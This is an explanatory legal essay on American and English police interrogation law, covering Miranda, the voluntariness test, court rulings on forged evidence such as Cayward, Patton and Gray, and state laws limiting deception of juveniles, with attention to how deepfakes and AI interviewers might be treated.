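# Regulating state use of synthetic media and AI agents in interrogation and investigation

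## How police question suspects and when a confession counts

Police interrogation is the questioning of a person suspected of a crime. In the United States, officers usually aim to get a confession, and they may lie to the suspect within limits that judges have set case by case. Police in England and several other countries learn instead to ask open questions and seek a full account from the suspect. Generative AI matters to both approaches because it can produce a convincing recording of an event that never happened and can carry on a conversation.

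Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. An AI interviewer is software that questions a witness or suspect and chooses each question based on the previous answers. An AI persona is an invented online identity, run by software, that talks to the targets of an investigation. Police can therefore use AI to produce the material they show a suspect, ask the questions, pose as a stranger online, or write the record afterwards. Judges will have to apply rules they made for human officers, many of them about confessions, to each of these uses.

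Logan (2025), in *Deepfakes in Interrogations*, imagines that police arrest two men for robbing a store and put them in separate rooms. Officers falsely tell the first man that his partner has named him. They show the partner an AI-generated video in which the first man appears to name him. Both confess. Logan writes that under current American law the first man's confession is voluntary and the partner's is "maybe" voluntary. Whether a jury hears the partner's confession depends on what happens at each stage between his arrest and his trial.

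### Custody, warnings and waiver

A suspect's rights at the station depend first on whether he is in custody. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which defined custodial interrogation as questioning that officers begin after arresting a person or restricting his freedom "in any significant way". According to Justia's *Confessions*, a commentary on the Fifth Amendment, judges now ask how free a reasonable person in the suspect's position would feel to stay silent. They consider the suspect's youth but not the officer's private suspicions. An ordinary traffic stop is not custody. Officers don't have to give Miranda warnings outside custody, so they have a reason to keep a conversation looking informal.

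Before questioning a suspect in custody, officers must tell him that he may stay silent, that the prosecution may use what he says against him, and that he may have a lawyer present, at public expense if he cannot pay. If he asks for a lawyer, the questioning must stop. He can waive these rights, provided he does so "voluntarily, knowingly and intelligently". If officers skip the warnings, the prosecution generally cannot use his statements to prove its case.

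Suspects commonly waive their rights, and Logan cites research finding that innocent people are especially likely to do so, perhaps because they think they have nothing to hide. The partner in the robbery case now has no lawyer in the room. No one has told him that officers may lie about the evidence, since the warnings do not cover it, and many people believe police are not allowed to.

The Court has narrowed *Miranda* over sixty years without overturning it. In 1968 Congress tried to restore the older voluntariness test in federal courts, but the Court struck down that statute in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), holding that *Miranda* was a constitutional decision. Mangino (2026), in *Landmark Decision of Miranda v. Arizona Turns 60*, lists several other rulings that have favoured the police. Since 2010 officers have been able to approach a suspect again after a break of at least 14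 days, even if he had asked for a lawyer. In 2013 the Court held that a man who stopped talking had not invoked his right to silence, so prosecutors could use the way he shuffled his feet and bit his lip as evidence of guilt. In 2022 the Court ruled 6–3 that suspects cannot sue officers for leaving out the warnings (Fortune, 2022). Officers must still give the warnings, as the ACLU acknowledged while criticising the decision in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects the Promise of Miranda Rights*.

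### Accusatorial questioning and the Reid method

Until the late 1930s American police regularly used the "third degree", meaning beatings and threats. When the Supreme Court decided *Miranda*, it found that interrogation had become "psychologically rather than physically oriented", and it used police training manuals to learn how it worked. According to the manuals, officers should get the suspect alone in a room they chose, treat his guilt as a fact, and ask why he did it rather than whether he did. Some included ways to stage evidence, such as having a witness, coached if necessary, pick the suspect out of a line-up. In a "reverse line-up", people posing as victims would accuse him of other crimes, in the hope that he would confess to the crime under investigation to escape the false accusations.

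Fred Inbau and John Reid compiled the best-known interrogation manual in the early 1960s, and the Reid method that it teaches remains the most widely used protocol in the United States. The method is accusatorial, meaning that the officer presumes guilt and works towards a confession. Logan quotes the scholar Richard Leo's account of its two steps. The interrogator first breaks down the suspect's confidence in his denials, until he believes that the police have caught him, that nobody will accept his story and that resistance is futile. The interrogator then persuades the suspect that his best option, given his situation, is to stop denying and cooperate. To do this, the interrogator may offer sympathy, suggest that the crime happened on the spur of the moment, or hint that the suspect might go home afterwards. A Reid instructor said that the key to handling denials is "to shut them up".

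Lies about evidence have most of their effect in the first step. A false evidence ploy means telling or showing a suspect that incriminating evidence exists when it does not. An officer might claim to see guilt in the suspect's face, to have an eyewitness, or to have matched the suspect's DNA. The Reid manual permits "outright lies concerning the existence of evidence", and its 2001 edition also recommended "visual props". The manual maintains that fictitious evidence alone would not make an innocent person confess, but much of the later research contradicts this. The partner's deepfake is a false evidence ploy that officers show to the suspect.

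In a bluff, the officer claims to have collected evidence, such as security footage, that someone will examine later, but does not claim that it incriminates the suspect. This threatens a guilty suspect but may reassure an innocent one. Logan describes research suggesting that some innocent people confess because they want to end a miserable session and expect the footage to clear them.

### Information-gathering interviews and PEACE

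Police in England and Wales use a different method, the PEACE model (Preparation and planning, Engage and explain, Account, Closure, Evaluation). The officer explains the purpose of the interview, then asks open questions that let the suspect give his own version at length. If that version conflicts with real evidence, the officer raises the discrepancy calmly, often near the end. Slobogin's *Manipulation of Suspects and Unrecorded Questioning* (2017) lists New Zealand, Norway and parts of Canada as other places that use the model. An American unit founded in 2010 to question high-value terrorism suspects developed a similar approach. Its interviewers build rapport and then make lying harder, for instance by asking for the events in reverse order.

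Supporters of PEACE point to confession rates of about 50 percent under both PEACE and Reid. Slobogin doubts the comparison. He thinks American rates are probably higher, some British officers still use Reid-type tactics, and British police warn suspects that staying silent now may harm their defence later, which also puts pressure on them. He accepts that information-gathering interviews yield more information and probably cause fewer false confessions, but he found no good evidence that they produce as many true confessions as the accusatorial method while producing fewer false ones.

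That gap matters less than it may seem. Slobogin's case for keeping manipulative techniques depends on the system catching false confessions before they do harm, and the stages after a confession are poorly suited to that.

### After the confession

Once the partner confesses, the police are likely to treat the robbery as solved. Logan collects research showing that investigators stop looking for other suspects, forensic examiners interpret evidence to fit the confession, and witnesses change their accounts to match it. The psychologist Saul Kassin calls the effect "corroboration inflation". A defence lawyer may then find evidence in the file that seems to support the confession but exists only because of it.

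The partner may then plead guilty. American prosecutors have far more power to press for pleas than they had in the 1960s, and a confession adds to that power. Logan adds that the rules on disclosure during plea bargaining typically prevent a defendant from learning that police deceived him. So the partner could plead guilty while still believing the video was real, and no judge would examine how officers got him to talk.

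If he fights the charge, his lawyer can file a motion to suppress, asking the judge to exclude the confession. The prosecution must then show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that he confessed voluntarily. The Supreme Court has never required police to record interrogations. Without a recording, the judge has to choose between the officers' account and the suspect's, because no one else was in the room.

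### The voluntariness test

The test the judge applies is older than *Miranda* and remains in force alongside it. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Dickerson*, "We have never abandoned this due process jurisprudence." A confession can therefore be involuntary even if the suspect heard the warnings and waived their rights.

The best-known wording of the voluntariness test comes from *Culombe v. Connecticut* (1961). The judge asks whether the suspect made an "essentially free and unconstrained choice" to confess. If he did, the prosecution may use the confession. If the police have overborne the suspect's will and critically impaired his "capacity for self-determination", using the confession violates due process. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated this test in *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), a case about whether the occupants of a car had freely agreed to a search. Judges look at the totality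 of the circumstances, which covers both the suspect's characteristics and the details of the interrogation, and no single fact is decisive.

The justices have weighed age, intelligence, isolation, refusal of a lawyer, and trickery without ranking them, so a police trainer would struggle to draw a rule from their decisions. In *Ashcraft v. Tennessee* (1944), they threw out a confession that came near the end of 36 hours of almost continuous questioning under bright electric lights. In *Stein v. New York* (1953), they accepted confessions from experienced criminals after twelve hours of questioning spread over 32 hours of detention, reasoning that pressure strong enough to break a weak person might not affect a hardened one. Ten years later, they excluded an experienced criminal's confession because the setting was inherently coercive.

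Critics say the formula is hollow as well as vague. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1990 that courts do not take it seriously, and that if they did, they would exclude nearly every confession made in custody, since few people choose freely when armed officers question them without a lawyer present.

Slobogin has proposed a firmer rule, the equivalency test, under which police may lie about a matter if the same statement, when true, would not be coercive. Officers may falsely tell a suspect that his partner has confessed, because they could say so if it were true. They may not invent a lynch mob, as Texas police did in a case that reached the Court in 1942, because a real one would terrify anybody. A deepfake of the partner confessing would probably pass, since police could show the suspect a genuine recording. Logan would reject that result because he thinks the falsehood itself is harmful,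 since it deprives a suspect facing seemingly irrefutable proof of the information he needs to choose rationally.

### *Colorado v. Connelly*

A judge must find that the police acted coercively before he can call a confession involuntary under the Constitution. In August 1983 Francis Connelly walked up to a uniformed officer in downtown Denver and said without prompting that he had murdered someone. The officer warned him of his rights, and Connelly kept talking. The next morning he became disoriented and spoke of voices. A psychiatrist later testified that Connelly had chronic schizophrenia and that the "voice of God" had told him to fly from Boston and either confess or kill himself. The Colorado courts suppressed his statements because he had not spoken of his own free will, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986) because the police had not coerced him.

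In *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "coercive police activity is a necessary predicate" to finding a confession involuntary, and that the coercion must have helped cause the confession. Because the officers had done nothing wrong, Connelly had no due process claim. Rehnquist allowed that Connelly's statements might be "quite unreliable", but left that question to state rules of evidence. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that the Court had always considered free will and reliability as well as police conduct, and had never before upheld the use of a confession that the defendant did not freely choose to give.

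Some of the history supports Brennan. English and early American judges excluded coerced confessions because they could not trust them. The Supreme Court moved away from that reason during the twentieth century, and by 1961 it held that involuntary confessions were inadmissible because of the methods used to obtain them, whether or not they were true.

At the suppression hearing, the partner's lawyer will therefore have to attack the video as coercive police conduct, and proof that the confession is false will not by itself win the motion. If the same deepfake had come from a vengeful friend instead of the police, the partner would have no due process claim, because under *Connelly* even "the most outrageous behavior by a private party" falls outside the Due Process Clause. An AI interviewer that a police department chose and switched on would presumably count as the department's own conduct,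 though the 1986 opinion does not cover machines.

A footnote in *Connelly* reduces his chances further. Rehnquist wrote that a confession caused by police misconduct does not automatically violate due process. He cited *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), in which officers had lied about an accomplice's confession and the Court still allowed the suspect's statement into evidence. If the judge in the robbery case follows that reasoning, the jury will hear the partner's confession, and he will have to persuade them that it is false. In a 1991 opinion that Logan quotes, the Supreme Court doubted that jurors can disregard a confession even when a judge tells them to.

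## Spoken lies and forged documents: where courts draw the line

American police may lie to suspects about evidence largely because of one sentence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969). The officers in that case used only spoken lies. Police have since presented suspects with forged laboratory reports, a staged witness recording and a sketch attributed to an eyewitness who did not exist. Judges disagree about whether these forgeries are worse than spoken lies, and a court facing its first interrogation deepfake will have to start from their decisions.

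### *Frazier v. Cupp* and the cases that followed

Prosecutors charged Frazier and Rawls with the same murder. After arresting Frazier, officers told him that he could have a lawyer and that the prosecution could use his words against him. He was reluctant to talk, so the interrogating officer falsely told him that Rawls had confessed. Frazier began to tell his story, then hesitated and said he thought he had better get a lawyer first. The officer replied that Frazier could not be in any more trouble than he already was, and Frazier confessed in full. Logan adds that police also offered him an excuse by suggesting that the victim had provoked the killing with homosexual advances.

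The justices upheld the use of the confession. They dealt with the lie in a single sentence, holding that it was, "while relevant, insufficient in our view to make this otherwise voluntary confession inadmissible". *Miranda* did not help Frazier because his trial came before that decision. The justices also thought the officer might have taken his remark about a lawyer as a passing comment.

Read carefully, the sentence means that a lie about evidence counts in the totality of the circumstances but does not settle the matter alone. Logan finds that most lower courts have instead used *Frazier* to reject challenges to false evidence ploys categorically, even though the sentence calls the lie "relevant."

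Lower courts have also applied the ruling to lies that are harder for a suspect to assess. Frazier knew Rawls and could judge whether Rawls was likely to have talked, but a suspect cannot do that with a laboratory result. Courts have accepted false claims about fingerprints, DNA, tyre marks, surveillance video and a nonexistent autopsy report. They also let confessions stand after police in Florida told a man that medical records showed he had the same venereal disease as the victim, and after police in Maine suggested that they had satellite images of a suspect's car at the crime scene.

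### Spoken lies that courts reject

*Frazier* did not overrule two earlier decisions in which the Supreme Court had thrown out confessions because of lies officers told about matters other than the evidence. In *Spano v. New York* (1959), an officer who was the suspect's childhood friend falsely claimed that a phone call from the suspect had put the officer's job at risk and that the officer's family would suffer. In *Lynumn v. Illinois* (1963), police told a woman that she would lose her children and their welfare benefits unless she cooperated.

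The Supreme Court of Hawaii turned that difference into a rule in *State v. Kelekolio* (1993). It called lies about the alleged offense, including lies about incriminating evidence, "intrinsic", and judges weigh them along with the other circumstances of the confession. Lies about other matters are "extrinsic". These include promises of divine salvation, medical treatment or leniency, and false statements about the law. An extrinsic lie is coercive per se if it is of a type likely to draw an untrue statement or to make someone confess regardless of guilt.

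The rule is easy to teach, but it treats every invented piece of evidence leniently, however overwhelming. Hawaii's judges have since become stricter about such lies. In *State v. Matsumoto* (2019), they suppressed a confession because officers had told a man he failed a polygraph when the result was inconclusive. A year later, in *State v. Baker*, they found coercion where police had repeatedly lied about "incontrovertible physical evidence" that directly implicated the suspect. The invented evidence mattered in *Baker* because it left so little room for an innocent explanation.

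Judge Richard Posner, who had called the voluntariness formula hollow in 1990, made a similar point with different reasoning in *Aleman v. Village of Hanover Park* (2011), a decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago. Police had falsely told a day-care operator that, according to doctors, a baby who collapsed in his care could only have been injured by his shaking. He lacked the medical knowledge to doubt this, so he concluded that he must be guilty. Posner objected that such a lie destroys "the information required for a rational choice".

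Taken literally, Posner's objection would also apply to *Frazier*, since a man who wrongly believes that his accomplice has confessed is choosing based on false information. The cases differ in degree because Frazier could still have thought that Rawls or the officer was lying, while the day-care operator had no grounds left to dispute what he was told.

### Two fake laboratory reports

In 1988 police in Florida suspected Paul Cayward, nineteen, of sexually assaulting and smothering his five-year-old niece, but thought they had too little evidence to charge him. With the knowledge of the state attorney's office, they wrote two false reports stating that a scientific test had traced semen on the girl's underwear to him. They put one on the stationery of the Florida Department of Criminal Law Enforcement and the other on that of Life Codes, Inc., a testing company.

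Cayward came to the interview willingly and waived his rights. After he repeatedly denied involvement, the officers showed him the reports and explained what they meant. The interview ended after about two hours, and he asked what would happen next. The investigator said a grand jury would hear the case and prosecutors would seek the death penalty. Cayward then confessed, first without a recording and later on tape.

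In *State v. Cayward* (1989), Florida's District Court of Appeal upheld a trial judge's decision to suppress everything Cayward said after he learned of the forged reports. The appeal judges accepted that police deception does not automatically make a confession involuntary. They also admitted that it was hard to justify a line between speech and paper "purely on legal grounds", given the egregious spoken lies that other courts had allowed. They drew the line anyway, writing that this type of deception "has no place in our criminal justice system". They believed they were the first American court to face the question, although Logan cites a federal judge in New York who barred a confession in 1978 after police had used a fake signed confession by a supposed accomplice.

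The judges gave four main reasons:

- **Effect on the suspect.** An official-looking document may impress a suspect more than a spoken claim, because it seems more permanent and reliable.
- **Expectations.** A suspect who has heard the *Miranda* warnings knows that police are trying to confirm their suspicions and expects some gamesmanship. Neither he nor the public expects officers to manufacture evidence.
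- **Records.** A false report can stay in the files after the people who made it have left, died or forgotten. Copies may reach the press or a courtroom. Florida did not require parties to authenticate documents that appeared to come from a state agency, and one of the two reports might have qualified.
- **Trust.** Approving the practice would lower respect for the police and might encourage them to forge warrants and court orders too.

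The judges did not ask whether the reports had caused the confession. Cayward confessed only after the investigator mentioned the death penalty, so a court that required proof of causation, as *Connelly* does, might have ruled differently. The Florida District Court of Appeal referred the question to the state's highest court, which dismissed the review in 1990 without resolving it.

### A staged eyewitness and an altered DNA report

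The danger to records that the Florida judges feared became real in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State v. Patton* (2003), though not in the way they had imagined. In August 1998 police in Camden found the body of a woman who had been shot nine times, and that evening they arrested Ronald Patton on a weapons charge. In the nineteen hours before they questioned him, investigators recorded a staged interview on audiotape. A sergeant played "Confidential Informant 150", a man facing drug charges who hoped for leniency, and two colleagues questioned him. He told them that he had seen Patton chase the victim down an alley and shoot at her. He also recognised a photograph of Patton and said he was worried about getting into trouble.

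Patton first said he had been at his girlfriend's house. When the officers played the tape, he demanded to know who was speaking, and then he confessed. The interrogation and confession took less than an hour. The trial judge praised the tape as an "astute decision by experienced investigators" and reasoned that such techniques would not make an innocent person confess.

The prosecutor then played the tape to the jury to show that the confession was voluntary. Both sides told the jurors that police had made the tape, but the jurors still had reason to believe parts of it because the officers had mixed in true information to convince Patton, including a woman's restraining order against him. His lawyer could not question an investigator about those details without confirming them. The trial judge told jurors not to treat the domestic violence allegations as true, but the tape also described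 a quarrel between Patton and the victim on the day she died. The appeal judges concluded that the prosecution had given the jury a "road map" of its case in a form the rules of evidence forbid.

The court reversed the conviction and adopted a per se rule. It observed that in the cases that allowed deception, the false information had come from the officer's own "voice", whereas the Camden police had manufactured an object. But the rule's wording covered fabricated evidence "that later finds its way into the trial", so a detective might have concluded that he could still use a forgery in the interview room if the prosecutor kept it out of court.

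A year later, another panel of the New Jersey Appellate Division closed that gap in *State of New Jersey v. Tatiana Chirokovskcic* (2004). Police suspected a housekeeper of killing her employer. A laboratory had found his blood on the outside of a rubber glove, but its tests of DNA from the inside could not rule out the housekeeper, the victim or an unidentified third person. A detective wrote his own version of the report, in which the DNA was hers and the blood and the DNA had both reached the glove at about 5 a.m. on a particular day, a time no test had produced. He testified that he wanted the report to look like "irrefutable scientific proof" that she was there during the murder.

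The housekeeper continued to deny the killing, but she admitted finding the body that day and touching it while wearing the gloves. The trial judge suppressed these statements before trial, and the New Jersey Appellate Division affirmed, reading *Patton* as a ban on fabricated tangible evidence in general. The court applied the ban even though the report mixed genuine findings with invented ones. Police could create a similar mixture with AI by altering a few seconds of real security footage.

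Both New Jersey panels pointed out that the Reid manual already discouraged the practice. The 2001 edition suggested visual props and case folders full of blank paper, but it advised investigators not to forge documents that seemed to come from an official source such as a crime laboratory. It cited *Cayward* for the risk that forgeries might enter the court system. That warning is about protecting court records, and it applies whatever effect a forgery might have on the suspect.

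### Kentucky's presumption and the Massachusetts videotapes

The Kentucky Supreme Court looked for a middle course in *Gray v. Commonwealth* (2016). About six months after James Anthony Gray's parents were shot, investigators called him to the sheriff's office, supposedly to discuss missing wills. After a break, he returned to a room filled with photographs of the murder scene. Officers had also put a piece of pecan pie and a Pepsi on the table to recreate the setting. They switched off the camera and questioned him for five and a half hours.

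They falsely told Gray that his parents' blood was on his clothes and in his vehicle, that he had gunshot residue on his clothing, and that an eyewitness and a video placed him at the scene. They also showed him a forged state police report linking his parents' DNA to the vehicle. When the camera came back on, he confessed, saying "I still don't believe I done it," but that with the evidence they had shown him, he must have. The first jury failed to agree, but a second convicted him, and he received a 45-year sentence.

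The Kentucky Supreme Court reversed the convictions. It created a rebuttable presumption rather than call every forged document coercive, though it thought the practice came "dangerously close". Once a defendant shows that police used falsified documents to induce a confession, judges presume the tactic was unconstitutional. The prosecution must then show that the documents did not overwhelm his will and were not a critical factor in his decision to confess. This reverses the usual burden in Kentucky, where the defendant must show that police coercion was the "crucial motivating factor".

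Prosecutors argued that Gray could not have believed the report because it was so badly made, with off-centre text and "DNA" in lower-case letters. The judges replied that he was a mechanic with limited education and that citizens should not have to distrust whatever the police show them. In most cases, prosecutors could not argue that an AI forgery was too crude to believe, because AI can easily produce a convincing one. It is unclear from *Gray* how the presumption would work in a closer case, because the judges relied on both the one forged page and the officers' hours of spoken lies.

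In *Commonwealth v. DiGiambattista* (2004), which Logan describes, Massachusetts police investigating an arson hinted at the suspect's involvement and had two videotapes with labels that falsely suggested a link between him and the fire. The tapes themselves contained no false evidence. The state's highest court wrote that lies about apparently irrefutable evidence cast "instant doubt" on whether a confession is voluntary, since even an innocent person would fear a wrongful conviction. It also relied on the officers' excessive efforts to play down the crime, so the tapes were not the only reason the prosecution lost. The judges paid more attention to how conclusive the supposed evidence seemed than to whether officers spoke the lie or wrote it on a label.

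### The courts that admit these confessions

Most American courts admit confessions that follow the use of forged evidence. The best-known example is the Nevada Supreme Court's *Sheriff v. Bessey* (1996). Detectives questioned Kevin Bessey about the sexual assault of a 14-year-old girl, which he denied. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Cops can falsify documents to obtain confessions*, a laboratory test had found none of his semen on a couch, but an officer wrote a false report of a positive result and showed it to him. Bessey then made several admissions. A trial judge excluded them and dismissed the charges, but the Nevada Supreme Court reinstated the charges.

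The Nevada majority used Hawaii's categories and classed the forged report as an intrinsic lie, which judges weigh with the other circumstances, because it concerned the strength of the evidence. The majority found nothing about the document that would have produced a false confession. It reasoned that an officer who may tell a suspect that an incriminating report exists may also hand him one, and called the contrast between speech and paper "a distinction without a real difference". The two dissenters would have allowed spoken lies but not fabricated physical evidence. They thought a suspect would find scientific evidence much harder to resist than an officer's allegations, and expected the "havoc and injustice" caused by forgeries to outweigh their benefits.

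The majority's reasoning is consistent, but one step is weak. The New Jersey Appellate Division noted that the majority did not explain why it believed the report would not have produced a false confession. That belief also depends on the confession's reliability, although the voluntariness test concerns police methods.

Courts in Virginia and South Carolina gave more attention to timing. In *Arthur v. Commonwealth* (1997), Virginia police showed a murder suspect "dummy" reports claiming that his fingerprints and hair were at the scene. He confessed only after a detective told him that the victim's parents wanted to know why the killing had happened, and he later wrote to them in private. The court found the confession voluntary and noted that police had kept the dummy reports in a separate file. In *State v. Von Dohlen* (1996), a South Carolina police artist drew a suspect while watching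 him through a one-way mirror, and officers then presented the drawing as an eyewitness's sketch. The court called this "reprehensible" but admitted the confession because it came an hour and a half later.

Maryland's intermediate appeal court gave the most careful answer to *Cayward* in *Lincoln v. State* (2005), a murder case. The court called it a "simplistic generality" to assume that a written lie always affects a suspect more than a spoken one, whatever its content, or that all written lies are equally coercive. It therefore treated false documents as one circumstance among many. The same court had already accepted a more theatrical trick, in which police secretly put invisible powder on a pen so that a suspect who used it seemed to have gunpowder on her hand when she took a fake gunshot test.

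Other courts have tolerated forged ballistics reports and, in *People v. Mays* (2009), a false graph that California police made after a sham polygraph test. The table compares the main rulings.

| Ruling | What police used | Confession | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cayward*, Florida, 1989 | Two fake laboratory reports | Excluded | Police may not manufacture evidence |
| *Von Dohlen*, South Carolina, 1996 | Fake eyewitness sketch | Admitted | Suspect held out for an hour and a half |
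| *Bessey*, Nevada, 1996 | Fake laboratory report | Admitted | No real difference from a spoken lie |
| *Arthur*, Virginia, 1997 | Fake fingerprint and hair reports | Admitted | Something else prompted the confession |
| *Patton*, New Jersey, 2003 | Staged eyewitness tape | Excluded | Tape tainted both interrogation and trial |
| *DiGiambattista*, Massachusetts, 2004 | Mislabelled videotapes | Excluded | Evidence seemed irrefutable, and police played down the crime |
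| *Lincoln*, Maryland, 2005 | False documents | No automatic exclusion | Effect depends on content and setting |
| *Gray*, Kentucky, 2016 | Fake DNA report | Excluded | Prosecution did not rebut the presumption |

### How *Cayward*'s reasons hold up

The claim that documents affect suspects more strongly than speech bears directly on coercion. The Florida judges said only that it "may well be" true, but experiments have since found that false evidence usually has more effect when people see it than when they only hear about it. Maryland's objection still holds, because an average effect does not prove that a clumsy sketch puts more pressure on a suspect than a confident lie about DNA. The claim therefore supports examining forgeries closely, or presuming them coercive as Kentucky does, better than it supports a per se rule. The case for a per se rule would be stronger for deepfakes if they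 were consistently more persuasive than older forgeries, because judges would have fewer weak examples to sort out.

The argument from expectations also applies to coercion. A suspect who knows that police bluff can discount what they tell him, but he is unlikely to discount a laboratory report. The *Bessey* majority did not really answer this point, because it compared what the law allows, not what suspects believe. However, the argument assumes that suspects expect spoken lies, and many do not know that police may tell them. Those suspects are unprepared for a spoken lie too, which leaves less reason to treat forged documents differently. In 1992, the scholars Jerome Skolnick and Richard Leo rejected the Florida court's distinction and argued for banning both forms of trickery.

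A forged report in a police file threatens court records just as much if the suspect never believed it. The Nevada majority dismissed the possibility that a forgery would reach a trial, without citing any authority, but a New Jersey jury did hear the Patton tape. Although the prosecutor introduced the tape deliberately and everyone knew it was fake, unlike the accident the Florida judges had predicted, it still harmed the defendant. A better answer is the practice in *Arthur*, where police had kept the forgeries apart from the real evidence. Most of the danger would disappear if a department marked and logged every forgery and stored it separately, though copying the file could bring the danger back.

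That makes the records argument an awkward basis for suppressing a confession. Under *Connelly*, a confession is involuntary only if police coercion helped cause it, and poor record-keeping does not coerce a suspect. Excluding the confession can still discourage police from making forgeries, and a state may exclude it under its own constitution, as New Jersey did in *Patton* on due process grounds.

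Trust in the police is likewise a matter of institutional integrity, which Nevada's and Maryland's arguments about a document's effect on a suspect do not address. Spoken lies presumably damage trust as well, so the Florida judges' argument also applies to them, which is further than the judges wanted to go. The judges had better grounds for predicting that forgery would spread to court documents. Logan lists a 2011 federal appeals decision that tolerated fake subpoena attachments supplied by prosecutors.

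The courts are therefore partly answering different questions. Maryland and Nevada asked whether a forgery overcame a particular suspect's will, which can reasonably be judged case by case. Florida and New Jersey also asked whether the state should produce false evidence at all, which does not depend on how the suspect reacted. In the imagined robbery case, the partner who confessed after watching a deepfake would probably win his suppression motion in New Jersey. In Nevada, his lawyer would have to show that the video overcame his will.

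### A lie about a machine: *State v. Garrett*

The most recent major ruling concerns a real test that police described falsely. In the Kansas Supreme Court's *State of Kansas v. Phillip Jason Garrett* (2024), a girl under 14 had accused Garrett of touching her, and he denied it at the Salina police station. Detectives asked him to take a computerised voice stress analysis, which is supposed to detect lies from stress in the voice. He worried that his nerves would affect the result. A sergeant told him that the test was "100% effective", even on people who were drunk or high. A defence expert later testified that it was no better than flipping a coin and that the literature put its accuracy between 15 and 50 percent.

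The test registered stress on a question about the allegations, but Garrett still denied them. A detective said he could tell Garrett loved the girl and that love had led him into a bad decision, and the officers said they wanted to tell the prosecutor he had cooperated. Garrett then admitted part of what she had described. The trial judge at first allowed the confession into evidence. Eighteen months later he changed his mind without a request from either side, mainly because the officers had misled Garrett about the test.

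The Kansas Supreme Court disagreed. The majority set out a two-step analysis. Judges first decide whether the police committed misconduct, considering what officers knew or could have learned about the suspect. If there was misconduct, they then ask whether it overcame the suspect's will. The majority found no misconduct and stopped at the first step. Garrett was an adult of apparently average intelligence, the interview was not long, and officers had read him his rights twice. No evidence showed that they knew how unreliable the test was. The majority also adopted an appeal judge's observation that the officers had mentioned the results only once or twice and had not lied about physical evidence, witnesses or surveillance footage.

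Justice Eric Rosen, in dissent, drew the opposite conclusion from that last fact. He wrote that officers in the earlier cases allowing deception had misrepresented physical evidence or witness statements, while the Salina officers had led Garrett to believe that a scientific test had absolutely proved his guilt. Garrett also could not safely refuse the test, because officers had presented it as the way to confirm his denials, and refusing would have looked like an admission. Rosen rejected the claim that the test had played a small part, since Garrett confessed less than ten minutes after hearing the results. Justice Wall joined him and added that the majority had used a "divide and conquer" method, excusing each tactic separately when the law required it to judge their combined effect.

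The majority's focus on what officers could learn about the suspect has already made a difference in Kansas. In February 2025, in *State of Kansas v. Henry Reynolds*, the Kansas Court of Appeals reversed the conviction of an intellectually disabled man whom a detective had questioned with the same kind of test. Psychologists estimated his IQ at 62 and 67, and he had to ask what "deception" meant. The detective testified that he had not checked Reynolds's education and that knowing about the disability would not have changed his methods. The judges found the confession both involuntary and untrustworthy. They held that exaggerating the test's reliability is deceptive, and that using the test to trick someone into a false confession may make the confession involuntary. The rule in *Garrett* therefore protects a suspect whose weakness officers can see, but it does much less for an ordinary adult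 facing evidence that seems indisputable.

Rosen thought that police would use deepfakes to exploit that gap, and predicted that they would soon test the limits by "creating fabricated images of a detainee at the scene of the crime". In his view, the majority's approval of the officers' claims about an unfamiliar technology suggested that this kind of deceit was "fair game". He may have overstated how much the majority allowed. It excused the officers partly because they had not lied about footage, so a lawyer whose client confessed after seeing a deepfake could argue that *Garrett* does not apply. The prosecutor could answer with Kansas decisions from 2005 that let police lie about fingerprints and eyewitnesses. Logan, writing in 2025, knew of no reported case in which police had used a deepfake in an interrogation, so neither side could cite a ruling on one.

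## Laws that forbid or limit deceiving a suspect

In Kansas, as in most American states, judges decide case by case which police lies go too far. Since 2021 some state legislatures have passed rules on police deception, nearly all for suspects under 18. The Missouri public radio station KBIA (2024) reported that police in every state could still lie to an adult during an interrogation. German law has forbidden police to deceive suspects since 1950, and English judges can exclude a confession that follows a lie, so other countries offer some evidence on whether police need deception.

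### American statutes for suspects under 18

Illinois and Oregon enacted the first of these laws in the same week of July 2021. Under the Illinois law, SB 2122, judges must presume a minor's confession inadmissible if an officer knowingly deceived the minor during custodial interrogation. The law defines deception as communicating false facts about evidence or making unauthorised statements about leniency. *Reid Policy on the Use of Deception During an Interrogation*, a guide from John E. Reid and Associates, the company behind the Reid method, includes this definition and sets out seven of the state laws.

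The Illinois bill passed the Senate 47–1 and the House 114–0. According to the Innocence Project's *Illinois Becomes the First State to Ban Police from Lying to Juveniles* (2021), the state's police chiefs and its prosecutors' association supported it. Route Fifty's *States Look to Ban Police From Lying During Interrogations* (2021) reported that the listed opponents included members of more than a dozen police departments and the head of the sheriffs' association.

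At least eleven states have such laws. KBIA counted ten in November 2024: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nevada, Oregon and Utah. Virginia joined them in July 2025. The states place similar prohibitions on officers, but some make it easier than others for prosecutors to use a statement obtained through prohibited deception.

| State | Starting point if police deceived a child | What prosecutors must prove to use the statement |
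|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Colorado, Nevada | Presumed inadmissible | The child spoke voluntarily (preponderance of the evidence) |
| Virginia | Inadmissible unless prosecutors prove otherwise | The child spoke knowingly, intelligently and voluntarily (preponderance) |
| Oregon | Presumed involuntary | The statement was voluntary and was not a response to the false information (clear and convincing evidence) |
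| Connecticut | Presumed involuntary and inadmissible | The statement was voluntary and deception did not induce it (clear and convincing evidence) |

A presumption that a child's confession is inadmissible if police lied to get it may change little when prosecutors can rebut it by a preponderance of the evidence. They already have to prove by that standard that any confession was voluntary, so their formal burden is about the same as before in Illinois, and in Colorado under the statute summarised in the Innocence Project's *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in Colorado*. Judges do start from exclusion and can no longer treat the lie as routine police work, but they can still admit the statement if they think the child would have confessed anyway.

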